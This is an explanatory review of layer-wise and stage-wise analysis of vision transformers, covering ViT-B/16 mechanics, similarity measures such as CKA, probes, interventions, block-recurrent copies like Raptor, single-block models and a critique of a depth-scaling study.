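# Layer-wise and stage-wise analysis of vision transformers and their failures

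## How a vision transformer works and how its layers are examined

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and passes the vectors together through a stack of layers with the same design. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the design almost unchanged from text transformers, replacing words with patches. After training on about 300 million labelled images, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories. Vision transformers now also supply image features to other systems, including language models that answer questions about pictures.

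Every layer of a vision transformer outputs a list of vectors in the same form, so researchers can stop the computation at any depth and examine what the vectors contain. Layer-wise analysis does this one layer at a time, while stage-wise analysis looks for runs of layers that do a similar job. Much of the interest is in failures. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, the depth at which the computation went wrong would be the natural place to attempt a repair, but both the architecture and the analysis tools make that depth hard to find.

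### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model with patches 16 pixels wide. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of length 768, the patch token. (The two lengths agree by coincidence. With patches of 32 pixels, 3,072 numbers go into the same 768.)

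The model then puts one more vector, the CLS token, at the front of the list. It doesn't correspond to any patch and starts out the same for every image. The model adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because attention treats its input as an unordered set and would otherwise give the same result for a shuffled image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts. The model has to learn from data that patch 15 is directly below patch 1.

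Twelve layers follow. Write $z_\ell$ for the 197 vectors after layer $\ell$, with $z_0$ for the vectors that enter layer 1. Each layer makes two updates:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP is a small two-layer network, and LN normalises each vector to a standard scale. After layer 12, a classifier computes a score for every class from the CLS vector alone. Some papers call the first layer 0.

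Attention works through 12 heads in parallel. From each token a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $t'$ is

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

where the softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to token $t$. A single layer can therefore carry information between opposite corners of the image. Its treatment of the content is simple, however: for given weights, a head only forms weighted sums of linearly transformed vectors.

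The MLP expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768, so it can build new features from what the token already contains. It processes every token separately, so only attention moves information between patches. For example, an MLP can't help judge whether two shapes in different corners match until attention has brought a description of both into one token.

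The plus signs in the two equations mean that each part adds its output to what is already there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, the vectors after any layer therefore equal the input vectors plus the sum of all updates so far. In ViT-B/16, there are 24 updates in total. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An earlier contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) tested the importance of the additive connections by training ViTs that lacked them in one chosen layer. The representations before and after that layer then had little in common, and when it was one of the middle layers, performance fell by 4%.

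### What the model trains on

What a vision transformer learns depends partly on its training objective, and a few objectives recur in this literature. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model learns to predict human-assigned labels. CLIP, from OpenAI, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and their captions. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. DINO, from Meta, uses no labels or captions. A "student" network processes one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network for another crop. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student. DINOv2 adds a task on hidden patches and uses a far larger, curated image collection. Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides about three quarters of the patches and trains the model to reconstruct their pixels.

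Supervised ViTs, CLIP and DINO usually apply their objective to the CLS token, so the patch tokens can hold any information that improves the CLS token. MAE and the hidden-patch task of DINOv2 constrain the patch tokens directly. A result for one kind of model may therefore not hold for another, even at the same size.

### Stages that designers build and stages that researchers find

"Stage" here means a run of consecutive layers that do a similar job. The word also has an older use. Hierarchical transformers such as Swin merge neighbouring patches at fixed points, so that the grid shrinks and the vectors widen, and their designers call the segments between these points stages. Convolutional networks such as ResNet have similar built-in changes in resolution. When Raghu and colleagues compared all pairs of layers within each model, the ResNets fell into clear lower and higher stages, whereas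 the ViTs had a much more uniform structure.

A plain ViT keeps 197 tokens of 768 numbers each from the first layer to the last, and its architecture doesn't divide the layers into stages. A claim that it has stages therefore needs evidence from measurements, and the result can depend on the measure used.

### Similarity between layers

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

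$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Comparing a token's vector before and after a layer shows how far the layer turned it. Comparing the vectors of two tokens in the same layer shows how similarly the model represents two patches. Similarity between neighbouring layers tends to be high because each layer starts from the sum that the previous layer produced.

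Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of images. Let $X$ hold the activations of $n$ images at one layer, one row per image, and $Y$ those of the same images at another layer, both with the column means subtracted. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who introduced the measure to this field, define its linear form as

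$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is easier to understand through the table $XX^{\mathsf T}$, which lists how similar each image is to each other image at the first layer. $YY^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and runs from 0 to 1.

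If a layer only rotated every vector by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between its input and output would be 0, but their CKA would be 1, because rotation preserves all relations among the images. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by invertible linear maps in general. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same value for any two representations whose activations are linearly independent across the $n$ images, which can happen once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are images.

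CKA has well-documented weaknesses. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 representations from a ViT and moved 2% of them outwards in random directions. CKA between the original and altered sets eventually dropped to nearly zero, although the other 98% had not moved. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), reports that shifting a single example can have the same effect, even when the classes remain as separable as before. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), this happens partly because CKA squares the size of each direction of variation, so the largest directions dominate. This matters particularly for ViTs because some produce high-norm tokens, a few patch tokens with vectors far longer than the rest.

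CKA can also miss damage to a model. The same survey describes a case where it still indicated high similarity between the original and modified representations after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Sample size is a smaller concern if researchers use enough images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 images. A block of layers that are similar to one another therefore suggests a stage, but doesn't show what those layers do.

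### Probes

A researcher can find out what a layer contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the image from the layer's activations while the ViT stays frozen. A linear probe computes $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$ from an activation vector $h$, where $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. If the probe does well on new images, the property is linearly readable at that layer.

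In a typical example, *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used a probe with 769 parameters at each of 13 depths in a supervised ViT-B/16 (the input vectors and the 12 layers) to predict from a single patch token whether an object boundary crossed the patch. Average precision, on which a perfect probe scores 1, was 0.456 before layer 1, 0.817 after layer 3, 0.833 after layer 5 and 0.617 after layer 12. The same probes on a ViT with random weights scored about 0.60 at nearly every layer, so by layer 12 the trained network was barely ahead of an untrained one.

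Sanghavi also probed for depth, the distance between camera and surface. The lowest error, 0.875 metres, came at layer 8. The paper's central evidence for a spatial hierarchy, in which boundaries come first and depth later, is the gap between this layer and layer 5, where the boundary probe peaked. However, the reported depth error at layer 5 is also 0.875 metres. The results at layer 3 support the ordering better, because the boundary probe was already close to its best there while the depth probe had hardly improved on its starting point.

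Probes can mislead in either direction. A large probe may learn the task itself from incidental patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control in which the probe has to learn random labels. A poor score also does not show that the information is gone. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test with greyscale images in which probes had to recover an object's identity or its usual colour. In two vision-language models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, both properties became harder to decode in the vision encoder and then became decodable again in the language model that received its output. The encoder had evidently kept the information in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

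### Attention maps

Each head computes a 197 by 197 table of attention weights, so a model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers produces 144 tables per image. Arranging the patch weights from the CLS token's row in a 14 by 14 grid gives the familiar picture of bright patches over a photograph.

Raghu and colleagues used the attention weights to calculate, for each head, the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it drew from, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while the highest layers had only long-range heads. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet lacked short-range heads in their lower layers and also performed much worse.

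An attention map shows which tokens a head draws from, but not what it copies from them. A patch with an attention weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. A patch token in layer 9 also no longer describes only its own patch, because eight rounds of attention have mixed other content into it. Barez and colleagues point to evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, so the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

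### Interventions

An intervention changes activations in the middle of a run and lets the remaining layers continue from there. In an ablation, the researcher removes something: a head, a token, or a single direction in the vectors. If $\hat w$ is a direction of length 1, for instance the weights of a linear probe after rescaling, then

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

deletes everything the probe could read along it and leaves the other 767 dimensions alone.

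The other common form is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a source image and a target image, copies the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ from the source run into the target run, and checks whether the output moves towards the source's answer. Some versions copy only part of a vector. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses training to find which directions to copy.

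An intervention can prove different things depending on where the researcher measures its effect. Sanghavi removed the direction that the depth probe used, and the probe's error rose by 49 to 165 percent, whereas removing random directions in layers 5, 8 and 12 made almost no difference. Because the effect was measured on the probe, this shows that the probe needs the direction but not whether the classifier uses depth at all, as the paper acknowledges.

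A further experiment swapped only the depth component at one layer and measured the effect with the probes of later layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at every layer. The decline could also arise because each layer has its own probe with its own direction. If those directions gradually diverge, later probes would detect less and less of the component even if it stayed unchanged.

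### Readable information and used information

An invented example makes the gap plain. Suppose a layer describes each image with two numbers. The first is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and the second is 1 for photographs taken by day and −1 for those taken at night. The rest of the network computes a dog score of 1.5 times the first number. A probe that looks at the sign of the second number tells day from night without a single mistake. Now remove that direction, $\hat w = (0, 1)$:

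| Image | Vector | Dog score | Vector after removal | Dog score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, day | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Dog, night | (2, −1) | 3 | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Cat, day | (−2, 1) | −3 | (−2, 0) | −3 |
| Cat, night | (−2, −1) | −3 | (−2, 0) | −3 |

Day and night can no longer be told apart, but the scores are unchanged, so the output did not depend on this property, even though it had been perfectly readable.

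In this example we know the formula for the score. In a real network we don't, and an unchanged score after a deletion is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the deleted information, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information in more than one place. Suppose the layer stores daylight twice, as a second and a third number that are both 1 by day and 0 at night, and the dog score is 1.5 times the first number plus the larger of the other two. A dog by day scores 4. Deleting either the second or the third number alone leaves the score at 4, but deleting both lowers it to 3. An experimenter who tried only one deletion at a time would wrongly conclude that daylight doesn't affect the score.

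Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the tokens from which a probe can read information are not always the ones that affect a model's answer. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it learned to do without error, and then probed and swapped its tokens at every layer. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping that token between a one-object and a two-object image did not change the answer. Swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers. For the patch tokens that contained objects, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, but swaps there had no effect. In the middle layers the probes did much worse, yet copying a single square's token from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer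 from 1 to 2, even though that square appeared in both images.

The study is small, with one model and 20 pairs of very plain images, and the swaps were imprecise. In a three-object example, copying a token from the full image raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The study still shows that a curve of probe accuracy is not enough to identify where the model performs its computation.

The same gap affects the search for the origin of an error. Suppose that in such a counting model a head in layer 5 fails to pass on one of the objects. The error is first present in a patch token and reaches the CLS token some layers later. A researcher who reads only the CLS token would see the wrong count appear at, say, layer 10 and look for the fault there. Sanghavi proposes probing each layer on the failing image to see whether a property never became readable or became readable and then faded.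 That would narrow the search, but Sanghavi does not test it on actual failures, and the layer where a property fades may only be passing on a mistake from an earlier layer.

Replacing activations with those from a successful run is a stronger test, provided the replacement is small. Copying all 197 tokens at any layer reproduces the successful run's output exactly, because the remaining layers receive no other input. Copying only the CLS vector after layer 12 also corrects every misclassification, regardless of where in the network the error began.

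## Do the layers form distinct stages?

The layers of a ViT can differ without forming distinct stages, because what they represent could change gradually from colours to object classes. To look for stages, some researchers describe what each layer represents, and others test whether neighbouring layers are so similar that one could replace another.

### What the layers contain

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) gives one-word labels to neurons in four 12-layer ViTs: a supervised model, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. The researchers treated the 768 MLP outputs in each layer as neurons and recorded their responses to 113,305 images. A separate CLIP model scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted each image. A neuron's label is the word that best fits the images that activate it most. Many neurons have no clear label, so the researchers kept only those whose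 match score was above their layer's average, about 310 to 330 per layer.

Most labels in the first layer are colours, but these have almost vanished by the last layer. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominate at the end. The number of different labels per layer starts below 100 and roughly doubles, partly because early neurons duplicate one another. In the first layer of the supervised model, for example, 19 neurons have the label "green". The labels also depend on the training objective. Almost half of MAE's labelled neurons in the middle layers respond to textures and materials, whereas about a quarter of CLIP's in the late layers respond to activities, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

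A ResNet-50 showed the same general order, from simple to complex features. In a convolutional network the architecture encourages this order, because early filters cover only a small part of the image. A ViT can combine distant patches from the first layer on, yet it also starts with simple features. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of nonlinear processing. Their method is limited, however, because it discards more than half of the neurons and can't properly describe a feature for which English has no common word.

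*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids both the single neurons and the fixed vocabulary. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

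TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a "feature". The researchers then described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. One feature in layer 0, the first layer, responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

In every layer, people in a blind test rated the features as easier to interpret than raw neurons. The ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than at either end. Middle-layer features responded to things like the space between two objects or a vanishing point. The low ratings may reflect the limits of human description as much as a property of the layers. Either way, we know least about the middle layers, which matter for recognising shapes.

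The same researchers traced how features build on one another. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects the class score through selected features in the next layer, and kept the three strongest per layer. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the features in layers 0 to 5 mainly represented green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape in layer 9. This is only one image, but it illustrates how recognisable steps can follow one another without a sharp break.

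The researchers repaired the supervised ViT by removing misleading features, which required knowing each feature's layer but not dividing the layers into stages. For example, ImageNet pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, and a graffiti feature in layer 9 contributed to the "freight car" score. The researchers looked for such features in seven classes, using one image per class, and removed them. They then tested how well the class score separated real members of the class from images with only the misleading feature. The average area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached an area of 0.917.

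### Uniform layers or separate blocks?

The dispute about boundaries comes from comparisons between layers. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found that ViT representations are far more uniform across depth than those of ResNets. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reported that the layers of many ViTs fall into a few contiguous blocks, with high similarity within each block and lower similarity between blocks. Jacobs and colleagues cite the 2021 paper among earlier observations of similar structure and don't present their finding as a refutation of it.

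Raghu and colleagues compared layers using CKA, which is unaffected by rotations, while Jacobs and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the same token's vectors at two layers, which can change when the vectors rotate. A layer that mainly rotates the vectors could therefore appear as a boundary in the second study but not the first.

Raghu and colleagues mostly examined supervised models trained on 300 million images, while Jacobs and colleagues examined models with a range of training objectives. Jacobs and colleagues compared whole layers, but Raghu and colleagues also included points inside each layer, such as the hidden activations of the MLP. This gave their similarity maps a fine grid pattern, which makes broader blocks harder to see. "Uniform" in the 2021 paper also meant uniform compared with ResNets, whose resolution changes at fixed points.

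Raghu and colleagues found a division between the two halves of the network when they compared, for each token, the length of the vector that a layer passes on unchanged with the length of the update it adds. In the first half, the CLS token received relatively small updates and the patch tokens large ones. In the second half, this was reversed. Jacobs and colleagues measured the angle through which each layer of DINOv2 turns a token and found a compatible pattern, with the CLS token turning most sharply in the late layers. A stage boundary for one kind of token may therefore not be a boundary for the other.

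### Finding the blocks

To locate the boundaries, Jacobs and colleagues first compute a table $S$ in which $S_{pq}$ is the average cosine similarity between layers $p$ and $q$. They give a run of layers from $i$ to $j$, with length $n = j-i+1$, the score

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}$$

which is the average similarity within the run. For a chosen number of blocks $k$, an algorithm then finds the boundaries with the highest total score. They call this a max-cut division. In the 12-layer DINOv2 ViT-B, numbered from 1, it gives these blocks:

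| Number of blocks | Layers in each block |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 |
| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 |

The algorithm always returns $k$ blocks, whether or not the network has any. In a hypothetical network where each of 12 layers rotates every token by 5 degrees in the same plane, the similarity between two layers depends only on how far apart they are. Yet the highest-scoring division into two blocks is layers 1–6 and 7–12. Steady change can therefore also produce a cut near the middle, so showing that the stages are real requires a further test.

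Jacobs and colleagues supply one by asking whether the layers in a block do the same work. Their block-recurrent hypothesis states that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the whole sequence of representations in a trained ViT. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the tokens after layer $\ell$ for image $x$. The hypothesis holds with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every $\ell$, there are blocks $B_1,\dots,B_k$, with $k$ much smaller than $\ell$, such that

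$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)}\circ\cdots\circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x)\big\rVert_F \le \varepsilon, \qquad n_1+\cdots+n_k=\ell$$

Here $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means $n_j$ applications of block $B_j$ with the same weights. The copy must match every intermediate layer, so one block can't do all the computation while the others pass its result along. The copy must also use about as much computation as the original. Any network satisfies the condition if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so it is more useful to measure how much a copy loses for a given $k$.

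### Training a copy with fewer blocks

Jacobs and colleagues trained the copy, called Raptor, on ImageNet images in two steps. They first trained each block separately on its own run of layers. At the start, part of the training signal came from "teacher forcing", in which the block receives DINOv2's true activations at one layer and predicts those at the next. The researchers phased this out over the first five of 20 epochs, so that the block had to continue from its own predictions. They then joined the blocks and trained the whole chain to reproduce layers 1 to 12 from the input vectors alone.

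With teacher forcing alone, the three-block version reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, because small errors accumulated from one application to the next. Training it on its own predictions raised accuracy to 72.7%, and further changes, including the joint training, raised it to 83.0%.

The researchers then froze both networks and trained linear classifiers on their final outputs. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. ViT-S is a separate DINOv2 model with vectors half as wide.

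| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (the original) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

With two blocks, Raptor keeps 96% of the original model's classification accuracy, and going from three blocks to four adds almost nothing. On segmentation, it keeps only 92% of the original score even with four blocks, and falls below ViT-S. This is likely because the ImageNet classifier uses the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, so errors in single patches can cancel out, while the segmentation classifier depends on each patch token being right. The layers in a block therefore seem interchangeable for the overall content of an image, but much less so for local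 detail.

Raptor also departs from strict reuse, because it adjusts the repeated block differently at each layer. A small network in every block takes the layer number and rescales the outputs of the attention part, the MLP and the whole block. Adding this signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% during development.

In a second test, Jacobs and colleagues altered DINOv2 itself rather than the copy, replacing one, two or three of its layers with other layers from the same network. Replacements from the same block preserved accuracy, while those from a different block made the model collapse. This is direct evidence that the blocks matter to the computation. But layers in the same block are also usually closer together, and greater distance alone could make a swap more harmful. A stricter test would compare replacing layer 7 with layer 6 and replacing it with layer 8, since both are adjacent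 to layer 7 but only one is in a different block.

The researchers also tested whether the position of the boundaries affects how well the copy performs. They fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-100 and trained copies of it with either max-cut or random blocks. The max-cut copies were often better by more than one standard deviation. So the boundaries carry some information, but the advantage is modest if they are supposed to separate different kinds of computation.

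### Why untrained networks are easier to copy

In small-scale experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that Raptor, which copies a ViT using a few repeated blocks, reproduces the activations of an untrained ViT better than those of a trained one. An untrained network hasn't learned any stages of visual processing, so part of Raptor's success must come from the architecture, and that success alone can't prove that training created stages.

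The additive connections can't fully explain why a single block can closely copy the ViT's layers. They may contribute, because if every layer adds a small update to a running sum, a single block that also adds small updates will stay close to the original. But removing these connections from an untrained ViT made the copy only slightly worse.

Training does change how well a copy works. The researchers trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips each layer at random with probability $p$ during training. Raising $p$ made the layers more similar and the copy more accurate, until training became unstable. This may be because training a network to work when any layer is missing encourages it to spread the same operation over several layers. When they let a ViT overfit its training images, the copy of its CLS token became less accurate. Block structure therefore depends partly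 on the training recipe, and a result for one model may not hold for another of the same size.

### Models that reuse one block throughout

If a trained ViT largely repeats a few operations, designers could build the repetition in from the start. Two studies from 2026 went as far as possible and used a single block for the entire depth. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch and compared them with ordinary ViTs under the same recipe. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, did the same with a stronger recipe, and then gave the block several MLPs to mix. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent:

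| Size | Byra and colleagues: one block | Byra and colleagues: ordinary ViT | Bulat and colleagues: one block | Bulat and colleagues: one block, four MLPs | Bulat and colleagues: ordinary ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 68.1 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Base | 77.9 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Large | 80.5 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 83.8 | 84.1 |

At Base size, reusing one block for every layer lowers accuracy by one percentage point in Byra and colleagues' study and by 6.4 points in Bulat and colleagues' study. In the first study, it cuts the parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million. The models with reused blocks perform similarly in both studies, so most of the difference comes from the ordinary ViTs they are compared with. Byra and colleagues' ordinary Base model is less than a point better than their Small one, so it gained little from its extra capacity. This weak baseline makes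 separate layers look less useful than they are.

Width also matters. When Byra and colleagues modified their Small model, widening its vectors helped much more than increasing the number of repetitions from 12 to 18 or the number of attention heads from 6 to 48. They also kept the width at 384 and the total at 12 applications, but divided the applications among more blocks. Two blocks used six times each reached 72.9%, four used three times each reached 76.4%, and six used twice each reached 78.1%, almost the same as 12 separate layers. A narrow ViT apparently needs about six different operations, compared with the two or three that suffice for most of DINOv2's classification accuracy.

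Bulat and colleagues recover the lost accuracy by letting the MLP vary with depth. For step $t$ of $L$, counted from 0, a small network called a router takes the relative depth $s_t = t/(L-1)$ and produces weights $g_{t,1},\dots,g_{t,E}$ that sum to 1. The model then averages the parameters $\theta_e$ of its $E$ stored MLPs:

$$\bar\theta_t = \sum_{e=1}^{E} g_{t,e}\,\theta_e$$

The design averages its MLPs into one and runs only that one, so extra MLPs require more storage but hardly any more computation. The attention part stays the same at every step. Trained to match only the final output of DINOv2 ViT-B, the design reached 79.4% on ImageNet with one MLP and 83.9% with eight, compared with 84.5% for the original. Segmentation improved from 39.7% to 45.8%, still short of the original's 47.5%.

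The learned weights resemble Raptor's blocks. In each model, one MLP has the largest weight for several steps in a row, then another takes over, although nothing in the training objective specifies such intervals. However, the router computes its weights from a single number that increases steadily with depth, and a small network of this kind tends to produce smooth changes, so the design would give something close to contiguous intervals anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers exchanged the weights among the MLPs. All 23 possible rearrangements of four MLPs made the final output less similar to DINOv2's, so it matters which MLP works at which depth.

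Byra and colleagues' model has no such freedom, but its behaviour still changes from step to step. The strongest attention from the CLS token fell on the object in the image most often around the middle of the 12 steps, then less often as classification accuracy kept rising. The researchers also removed 60% of the directions in the matrix that computes the attention values. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose which directions to keep separately for each step, and about 23% when they used one choice for all steps. Assigning the separate choices to the wrong steps also reduced accuracy.

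The same weights can thus serve different purposes at different depths, because the tokens that enter the block have changed. This distinguishes two meanings of "stage" that the block-recurrent hypothesis combines. Layers may form a stage because they apply the same operation, or because they serve the same purpose, as in the perceptual and relational stages that researchers have described for same-different judgement. A copy with three blocks is evidence for stages in the first sense but provides little evidence about the second.

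### Does a deeper model use its stages badly?

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues described a different problem with depth in very deep ViTs, attention collapse, in which the attention maps of successive layers become increasingly similar until extra layers add little. Their remedy, re-attention, mixed the maps of different heads with a learned matrix to make the maps more varied. Dong and colleagues showed in the same year that a network made only of attention layers rapidly loses the differences between tokens. The residual connections and MLPs in a standard ViT counteract this.

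*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) revives the idea that depth can do harm and explains it through stages. Krishna Kumar compares pretrained ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, which have 12 layers each, with ViT-L/16, which has 24, and mainly measures how similar an image's patch tokens are to one another at each layer after subtracting their mean. According to Krishna Kumar, all three models go through a "Cliff", where position embeddings make the patches less similar, a "Plateau" of low similarity, and a "Climb" in the last few layers, where similarity rises again.

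The Climb is supposed to prepare the classification. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to gather around their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. Krishna Kumar measures how far the class means are from equal angles with a score called NC2, where lower is better. ViT-B scores 1.679, ViT-S 3.420 and ViT-L 4.173, so the largest model is the farthest from equal angles.

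The study's own measurements don't support a shared three-part pattern. The Plateau is 6 layers long in ViT-S, 14 in ViT-L and 12 in ViT-B, which leaves ViT-B no layers for a Climb. The centred similarity also ends high only in ViT-L, at 0.111. In the other two models it peaks in layer 6 (counting from 0), then falls from 0.084 to 0.012 in ViT-S and from 0.014 to 0.005 in ViT-B.

The measure is also problematic because subtracting the mean forces the 196 patch vectors to sum to zero. If they all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine must be exactly −1/195, or about −0.005, whatever the image shows. The lowest values on the Plateau are −0.004 and −0.005. Anything higher requires vectors of unequal length. For example, a few very long (high-norm) tokens would pull the mean towards themselves, and after subtraction most of the others would point the opposite way. The rise in ViT-L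 may therefore reflect such tokens rather than patches becoming more similar.

Without the subtraction, the average cosine between patches does rise in the late layers of all three models. In ViT-B it goes from 0.232 in layer 7 to 0.686 in layer 11. This fits the finding by Jacobs and colleagues that late layers of DINOv2 move the patch tokens increasingly in the same direction. Such a final stage may well exist, but it doesn't distinguish ViT-B from ViT-L.

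To explain the difference in geometry, Krishna Kumar introduces the Information Scrambling Index. At each layer, one linear decoder tries to reconstruct every patch's original embedding from that patch's own token. A second decoder can also combine the tokens of all patches. The quality of each reconstruction is

$$\mathrm{InfoX} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{oracle}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{null}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

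where MSE is the mean squared error, the oracle reconstructs perfectly and the null decoder outputs only zeros. The index is the difference

$$\mathrm{ISI}(\ell) = \mathrm{InfoX}_{\text{all}}(\ell) - \mathrm{InfoX}_{\text{self}}(\ell)$$

A positive index means that some information about a patch is now available in other patches' tokens. After the first few layers, the index stays between 0.004 and 0.009 in ViT-B and close to zero in ViT-S. In ViT-L, it rises from 0.006 in layer 11 to 0.031 in layer 23. Krishna Kumar interprets the ViT-B pattern as controlled exchange between patches and the ViT-L pattern as excessive mixing that wastes depth.

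The accuracy of probes on the CLS token, however, indicates that layers 17 to 21 of ViT-L are useful. Between these layers, the index rises from 0.018 to 0.026 and probe accuracy rises from 52.8% to 82.2%, the steepest improvement in the network. By the last layer, ViT-L reaches 85.5%, compared with 84.2% for ViT-B and 78.8% for ViT-S. The study stresses that ViT-L reaches about the same accuracy at layer 18 as ViT-B does at layer 8, but both models get there after roughly three quarters of their depth, since these are the 19th of 24 layers and the 9th of 12.

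Some of the summary figures conflict with the detailed ones. The study reports that probe accuracy rises from the first to the last layer by 34.1 points for ViT-B and 29.5 for ViT-L, but its layer-by-layer results imply gains of about 82 and 83 points. In a second set of NC2 scores for the final layer, ViT-S scores 0.564, ViT-B 0.486 and ViT-L 0.541. ViT-B is still best, but ViT-S replaces ViT-L as the worst, and the differences between models are far smaller.

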